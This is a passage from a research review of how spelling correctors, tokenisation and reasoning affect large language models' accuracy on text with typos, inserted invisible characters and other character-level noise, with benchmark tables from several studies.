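A spelling corrector can repair text before it reaches the model, without changing the model. Tao and colleagues describe correction and text normalisation as the main approach in deployed systems. They also cite a 2019 defence by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton that uses a word-recognition model against misspellings chosen by an attacker.

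Belinkov and Bisk tested correction with Google Translate. They ran Google's spellchecker on text with natural errors and accepted its first suggestion every time.

| BLEU | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 43.3 | 38.7 | 26.5 |
| Natural errors | 16.7 | 18.6 | 12.3 |
| Natural errors, after correction | 21.4 | 25.0 | 11.2 |

Correction recovered 18% of the loss in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech translations worse. The spellchecker often had only one suggestion in French and German, but in Czech it often offered a long list of possible word forms, and choosing the right one would have required understanding the grammar. A modern corrector that uses the whole sentence should choose better, although we can't tell from these results by how much. Salesky and colleagues' experiments with swapped letters also had uneven results, as the subword model made a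 large gain in French and none in German.

A corrector can also damage text that was right. It may change an unusual surname into a common word, "cygnet" into "signet", or a variable name into an English word, which could break the program. The model then receives a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is wrong.

Most words in ordinary text are spelled correctly, so a corrector that wrongly changes even a small share of them can add more errors than it fixes. Suppose a corrector fixes 80% of typos but wrongly changes 2% of correct words. In a 100-word message with two typos, it will on average fix 1.6 words and damage about two. If the message has 20 typos, it will on average fix 16 words and damage 1.6.

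Tao and colleagues expect correction to be most useful for search systems built on embedding models. When they replaced 10% of the characters in queries to a collection of scientific papers, the models' retrieval scores fell to 56–77% of their level on clean queries, compared with 92–97% when 10% of the words were missing. The researchers did not test a corrector on these queries. Scientific queries contain many rare terms, so a general-purpose spellchecker could easily remove the word that identifies the right paper.

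## How much character noise large models withstand

A spelling corrector is unnecessary if the model can read damaged text itself. Some subword models can read text with much heavier noise than ordinary typing errors. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted extra characters after every character of maths problems, and the best model still solved most of them. But this noise was regular and left every original letter in place. Models have more trouble with typos, which replace, remove or reorder letters, than this result would suggest.

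### An invisible character after every letter

Zhuo and colleagues wanted to stop people from cheating in online exams, where they can paste the questions into a chatbot. Their method adds variation selectors, Unicode characters with no visible shape of their own, after every letter, space and punctuation mark. A person sees the normal question, but the copied text includes the extra characters. The method chooses at random among the 256 variation selectors. With one after each character, the tokeniser turns "the" into six tokens, with a noise token after each letter.

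The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. The answers are whole numbers, so guessing would score almost nothing.

| Model | Clean | 1 insertion | 2 insertions | 3 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
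| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

All seven rows are within three points of one another on clean text, but with one insertion the relative accuracy drop is 0.06 for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 0.89 for Llama 3.1 70B. Clean accuracy therefore does not predict how well a model copes with this noise. Models also differed widely on programming. On 100 contest problems from the Chinese site Luogu, three insertions lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's score from 60.8 to 40.8 and that of Qwen3-30B with thinking from 53.2 to 0.8.

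The models tolerate regular noise much better than irregular noise. When Zhuo and colleagues always inserted the same variation selector, Qwen3-30B with thinking turned off scored 67.1%, compared with about 2% when they drew from all 256 (apparently with three insertions in both cases). Its accuracy was 43.4% when they inserted exactly one selector, but 25.8% when they inserted a random number between zero and two, although the average number was the same.

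Input length also affects robustness. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background text before each question and added noise to both. With the longest background and one insertion per character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2%. Without noise, the same background lowered accuracy by only about one point. GSM8K questions are only a few sentences long, so the high scores in the table may not carry over to longer documents.

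### Broken words or added noise?

The insertions break every word into single characters and add meaningless tokens. Zhuo and colleagues measured the first effect alone by giving the models clean questions with one token per character.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 91.5% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 0.07 |
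| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 0.16 |

When input was only split into characters, the smallest models were the only ones to lose a large share of their accuracy. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models tolerate unfamiliar segmentations. Qwen3-30B lost 2.7 points from splitting alone, but 50.7 points when an invisible character was also inserted after each one. Splitting by itself therefore explains little of the loss, though it may make the noise harder to ignore.

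An experiment with visible noise gives the most direct evidence that tokenisation can do harm. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted one letter "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B scored only 3.2%, lower than its score with two. The tokeniser often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter. For example, "cat" becomes "cAaAtA", in which a tokeniser may find "At". When the researchers forced every character into a separate token, one "A" no longer did more harm than two.

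The characters were the same in both cases, so the token boundaries must have caused the anomaly. More boundaries improved the model's accuracy here because they prevented tokens that mixed real letters with noise. This supports the idea, suggested by the retokenisation experiments, that misleading tokens do more harm than extra boundaries. Typos can also produce misleading tokens, but the test covers only one model and a kind of noise that no typist would produce.

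### Asking the model to rewrite the question

Zhuo and colleagues measured how often models write out a clean version of a corrupted question before solving it, using Qwen3-30B to classify the answers. With one insertion per character and no special instructions, Qwen3-30B, run without thinking, wrote out a clean version in 67.3% of its answers, while Llama 3.1 70B did so in 5%.

Qwen3-30B solved 93% of the problems it had rewritten correctly. When its rewrite contained a mistake, it solved 28%, slightly fewer than the 33% it solved without rewriting. The questions that are easiest to restore may also be the easiest to solve, so this doesn't prove that rewriting helps. A better test is to make the models rewrite more often, either by telling them to remove the noise first or by showing them one worked example. The table gives accuracy with one insertion.

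| Model | No instruction | Told to remove noise | One worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 57.5% | 72.8% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0% | 16.2% | 50.8% |

The gains are large, but they may come partly from the model learning that the text contains noise, which both kinds of prompt reveal. Rewriting also helped little with three insertions, where the worked example raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy only from 2.6% to 8.5% and left Llama's at about 1%.

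### Removing noise inside the model

To rewrite a question, the model first has to work out which words the question contains. Zhuo and colleagues think it more likely that the model's layers gradually recover the meaning, a process they call implicit denoising, than that the model follows a rule such as skipping every second token and copying the rest. They point out that the model wrote "the" as one ordinary token, rather than as t, h and e, even when their worked example spelled out the clean text one character at a time.

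Zhuo and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that some attention heads in Qwen3-14B attend mainly to the real characters. In Qwen3-30B, the hidden states for clean and noisy text had a similarity above 0.6 in most layers, but this fell as the noisy text got longer. They argue that a fixed rule would work equally well at any length.

These results are inconclusive, because an attention head that attends to the real characters could equally be implementing a skipping rule, and a model may apply a rule less reliably over a long text. Zhuo and colleagues present these measurements only as first attempts.

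Jain and colleagues found some evidence that models acquire this tolerance in training. They measured how far typos moved the hidden state of a prompt's last token in OLMo-2 7B. During pre-training, the average shift shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. Retokenised prompts produced the same pattern. The last layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, so the growth there may not reflect any further processing of the noise. We would expect the shift to shrink if the model were learning to correct its input, although a general change in the size of the hidden states could also contribute.

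### Ordinary typos, task by task

The insertion test is little evidence of how models handle deleted or substituted letters, which Zhuo and colleagues leave for future work. Chai and colleagues had tested both in 2024 on Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo. They used MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. They either shuffled the letters within words or added, deleted and replaced characters with a combined probability of 30%.

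Adding, deleting or replacing characters did more damage throughout than shuffling letters. GPT-4 Turbo kept a high accuracy with shuffled letters, but every model, whatever its size, clearly got worse with the other changes. Chai and colleagues give these results mainly in graphs. Their BPE-dropout experiment used character manipulation tasks, such as finding the fourth letter of a word, so it is only indirect evidence that dropout helps with typos. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), which reviews other early tests, describes GPT-4 as the most robust model and nearly as resilient as humans.

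In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with one typo per damaged word, either a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key or two adjacent letters swapped. Besides HellaSwag and GSM8K, they used BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and PIQA, in which a model chooses the better of two ways to do a practical task. The table gives the average accuracy of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters when 10% of words were damaged. The last two columns show how much of their lead over guessing the models lost.

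| Task | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swaps | Lead lost, slips | Lead lost, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 26% | 20% |
| PIQA | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 55% | 55% |
| HellaSwag | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 37% | 41% |
| GSM8K | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 19% | 35% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable, but this depends on the measure. GSM8K loses the most points under swaps. After allowing for guessing, PIQA is the most fragile task under both kinds of noise, and GSM8K is the least affected by keyboard slips. PIQA's questions are short, so a model has little context for guessing a damaged word, whereas a BoolQ passage often repeats the relevant information.

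When 30% of words were damaged, average accuracy on GSM8K fell to 19.1% with slips and 11.2% with swaps, and the models did no better than guessing on PIQA. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" hardly changed any score.

Much of the drop in GSM8K accuracy comes from altered numbers, which no reader could detect. Among problems that the models had solved without noise, swaps caused a wrong answer 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% of the time when they didn't, so altered numbers don't explain the whole drop. In another test, swaps in the relevant part of a maths problem lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swaps in an irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5.

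Larger models withstood noise better. The largest model in TokSuite was the most robust to typos. On one set of 100 GSM8K questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% without noise, 90% with keyboard slips and 79% with swaps. Its accuracy on BoolQ didn't fall. On harder algebra problems, its accuracy fell from 68% to 62% with slips and 60% with swaps. It lost 30 points on a Chinese maths test, but the "keyboard" noise in that test replaced characters with their neighbours in the Unicode table, which isn't how people mistype Chinese.

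### Is the broken-up word to blame?

Zhu and colleagues blame how the tokeniser splits misspelled words. They found that models give disproportionate attention to the resulting fragments. Across all their tests, the more a typo changed the tokens, the more likely the model was to give a wrong answer.

Their attempt to separate this effect from that of longer input is less convincing. On 500 GSM8K questions, keyboard slips lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 5 points, harmless words that added the same number of tokens lowered it by 3, and swaps lowered it by only 1. In the main test, at the same noise rate, slips had lowered the same model's score by 18 points and swaps by 28. Given such a large discrepancy between the two tests, the difference between 5 and 3 points means little.

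Simulated scanning errors are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. They broke up more words than slips or swaps did, but Llama 3.3 70B still scored 91% on GSM8K with errors in 10% of words and 93% with errors in 20%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce fragments that are common in the model's training data. Another possible explanation is that the errors rarely changed one number into another.

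The fragments seem to help the model as well as harm it. When the researchers reduced the attention that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unusual tokens, its GSM8K accuracy fell by up to 31 points. They take this to mean that the model partly reconstructs words from their fragments. However, they chose tokens whose hidden states were far from the average, so they may also have suppressed undamaged words or numbers.

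A sharp drop in accuracy may come from the form of a model's answers rather than a failure of comprehension. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, tested small models with stray spaces, such as one after "Answer:". This lowered Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense from 43.0% to zero, worse than guessing. Restricting the output to the permitted answers, and listing them in the prompt, brought its accuracy back to over 40%. The model had probably been answering in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

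### Realistic typos in several languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided the problem of altered numbers by leaving digits and number words intact. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing on the keyboard for each language. It puts typos more often in long words and later letters, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. In English, people judged an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 with random edits.

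The study tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. The table gives the accuracy of one of these, Gemma 3 4B, averaged over up to four languages. The typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words.

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 55.8% | 49.3% | 43.2% |
| Belebele (questions about a passage) | 76.6% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
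| MMMLU (multilingual MMLU) | 43.4% | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| MGSM (multilingual GSM8K) | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

On MGSM, the model scored more than 70% as high with seven typos for every ten words as it did with one. With random edits at the higher rate, its score was only 12.0%. Zhao and colleagues think realistic typos do less harm because similar ones occur in training data. If the random edits also changed numbers, that could explain much of the gap.

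Zhao and colleagues also conclude that reasoning tasks are especially fragile and that XNLI is relatively robust. But raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% cut this model's MGSM score by 28% and its XNLI margin above chance by 56%. Maths tasks such as MGSM may look fragile partly because a model can't score on them by guessing.

Larger models withstood typos better in two of the three model families. At a 10% typo rate, the average relative drop in score fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo 2. In Qwen3, the drop was 5.7% for both the smallest and the largest. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores but did not reduce the drop.

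The differences between languages are less regular than the paper's conclusion that English is consistently among the most robust. These are the relative drops at a 10% typo rate, where a negative value is a gain:

| Model family | English | German | Russian | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −2.0% | 1.5% | 11.9% | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
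| OLMo 2 | 3.0% | 6.4% | 15.8% | 8.6% | 5.9% |

Typos hurt Qwen3 more in English than in German or Russian. The averages may cover different tasks in different languages, so small gaps are hard to interpret. Translation gives clearer evidence that English has an advantage, since typos did less harm when Gemma translated from English than into it.

### Does reasoning help?

Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. They used 100 questions per task and damaged 10% of words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

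| Task | Off: clean | Slips | Swaps | High: clean | Slips | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Even this much stronger model lost accuracy to typos, and on average it lost more with reasoning than without. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps, but they did not test this explanation. The result is also uncertain, because the gap of about six points under keyboard slips is only about twice its standard error, and on PIQA the model did better with reasoning under both kinds of noise.

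A larger drop in accuracy can also come with a higher score on misspelled text. When GPT-4o had to answer GSM8K questions directly, it scored 42% on clean text and 40% on text with swapped characters. When it could write out its steps, it scored 90% and 70%, a drop of 20 points instead of 2.

With inserted characters, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B by 13 to 18 points, depending on the number of insertions. The type of noise may explain the difference from GPT-5.4, because inserted characters leave the whole question recoverable, while a swap can make a number impossible to recover. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested models that use software tools, with noise much broader than typos, and also found no close relationship between reasoning ability and robustness. It reports that reasoning models often fail to filter out noise and instead invent information that makes it seem sensible.

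Rewriting the question first, which helped a lot with insertions, was unreliable with typos. Zhu and colleagues tried it with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions per task. On GSM8K, it recovered half of the loss from keyboard slips and none of the loss from swaps. On BoolQ, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model changed parts of the passage it needed for the answer. Just warning the model about noise lowered accuracy in all four conditions. Rewriting by the larger Llama 3.3 70B fully restored accuracy on BoolQ with keyboard slips, but improved neither GSM8K score.

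Both studies of reasoning compare accuracy rather than output length, so they don't show how much extra text a model has to write to gain robustness. Rewriting a short question, at least, should add little text. A clean GSM8K question takes about 60 tokens with Llama's tokeniser, so copying it out adds roughly that many to the answer. With one insertion per character, giving Qwen3-30B one example of such rewriting raised its accuracy more than thinking did.
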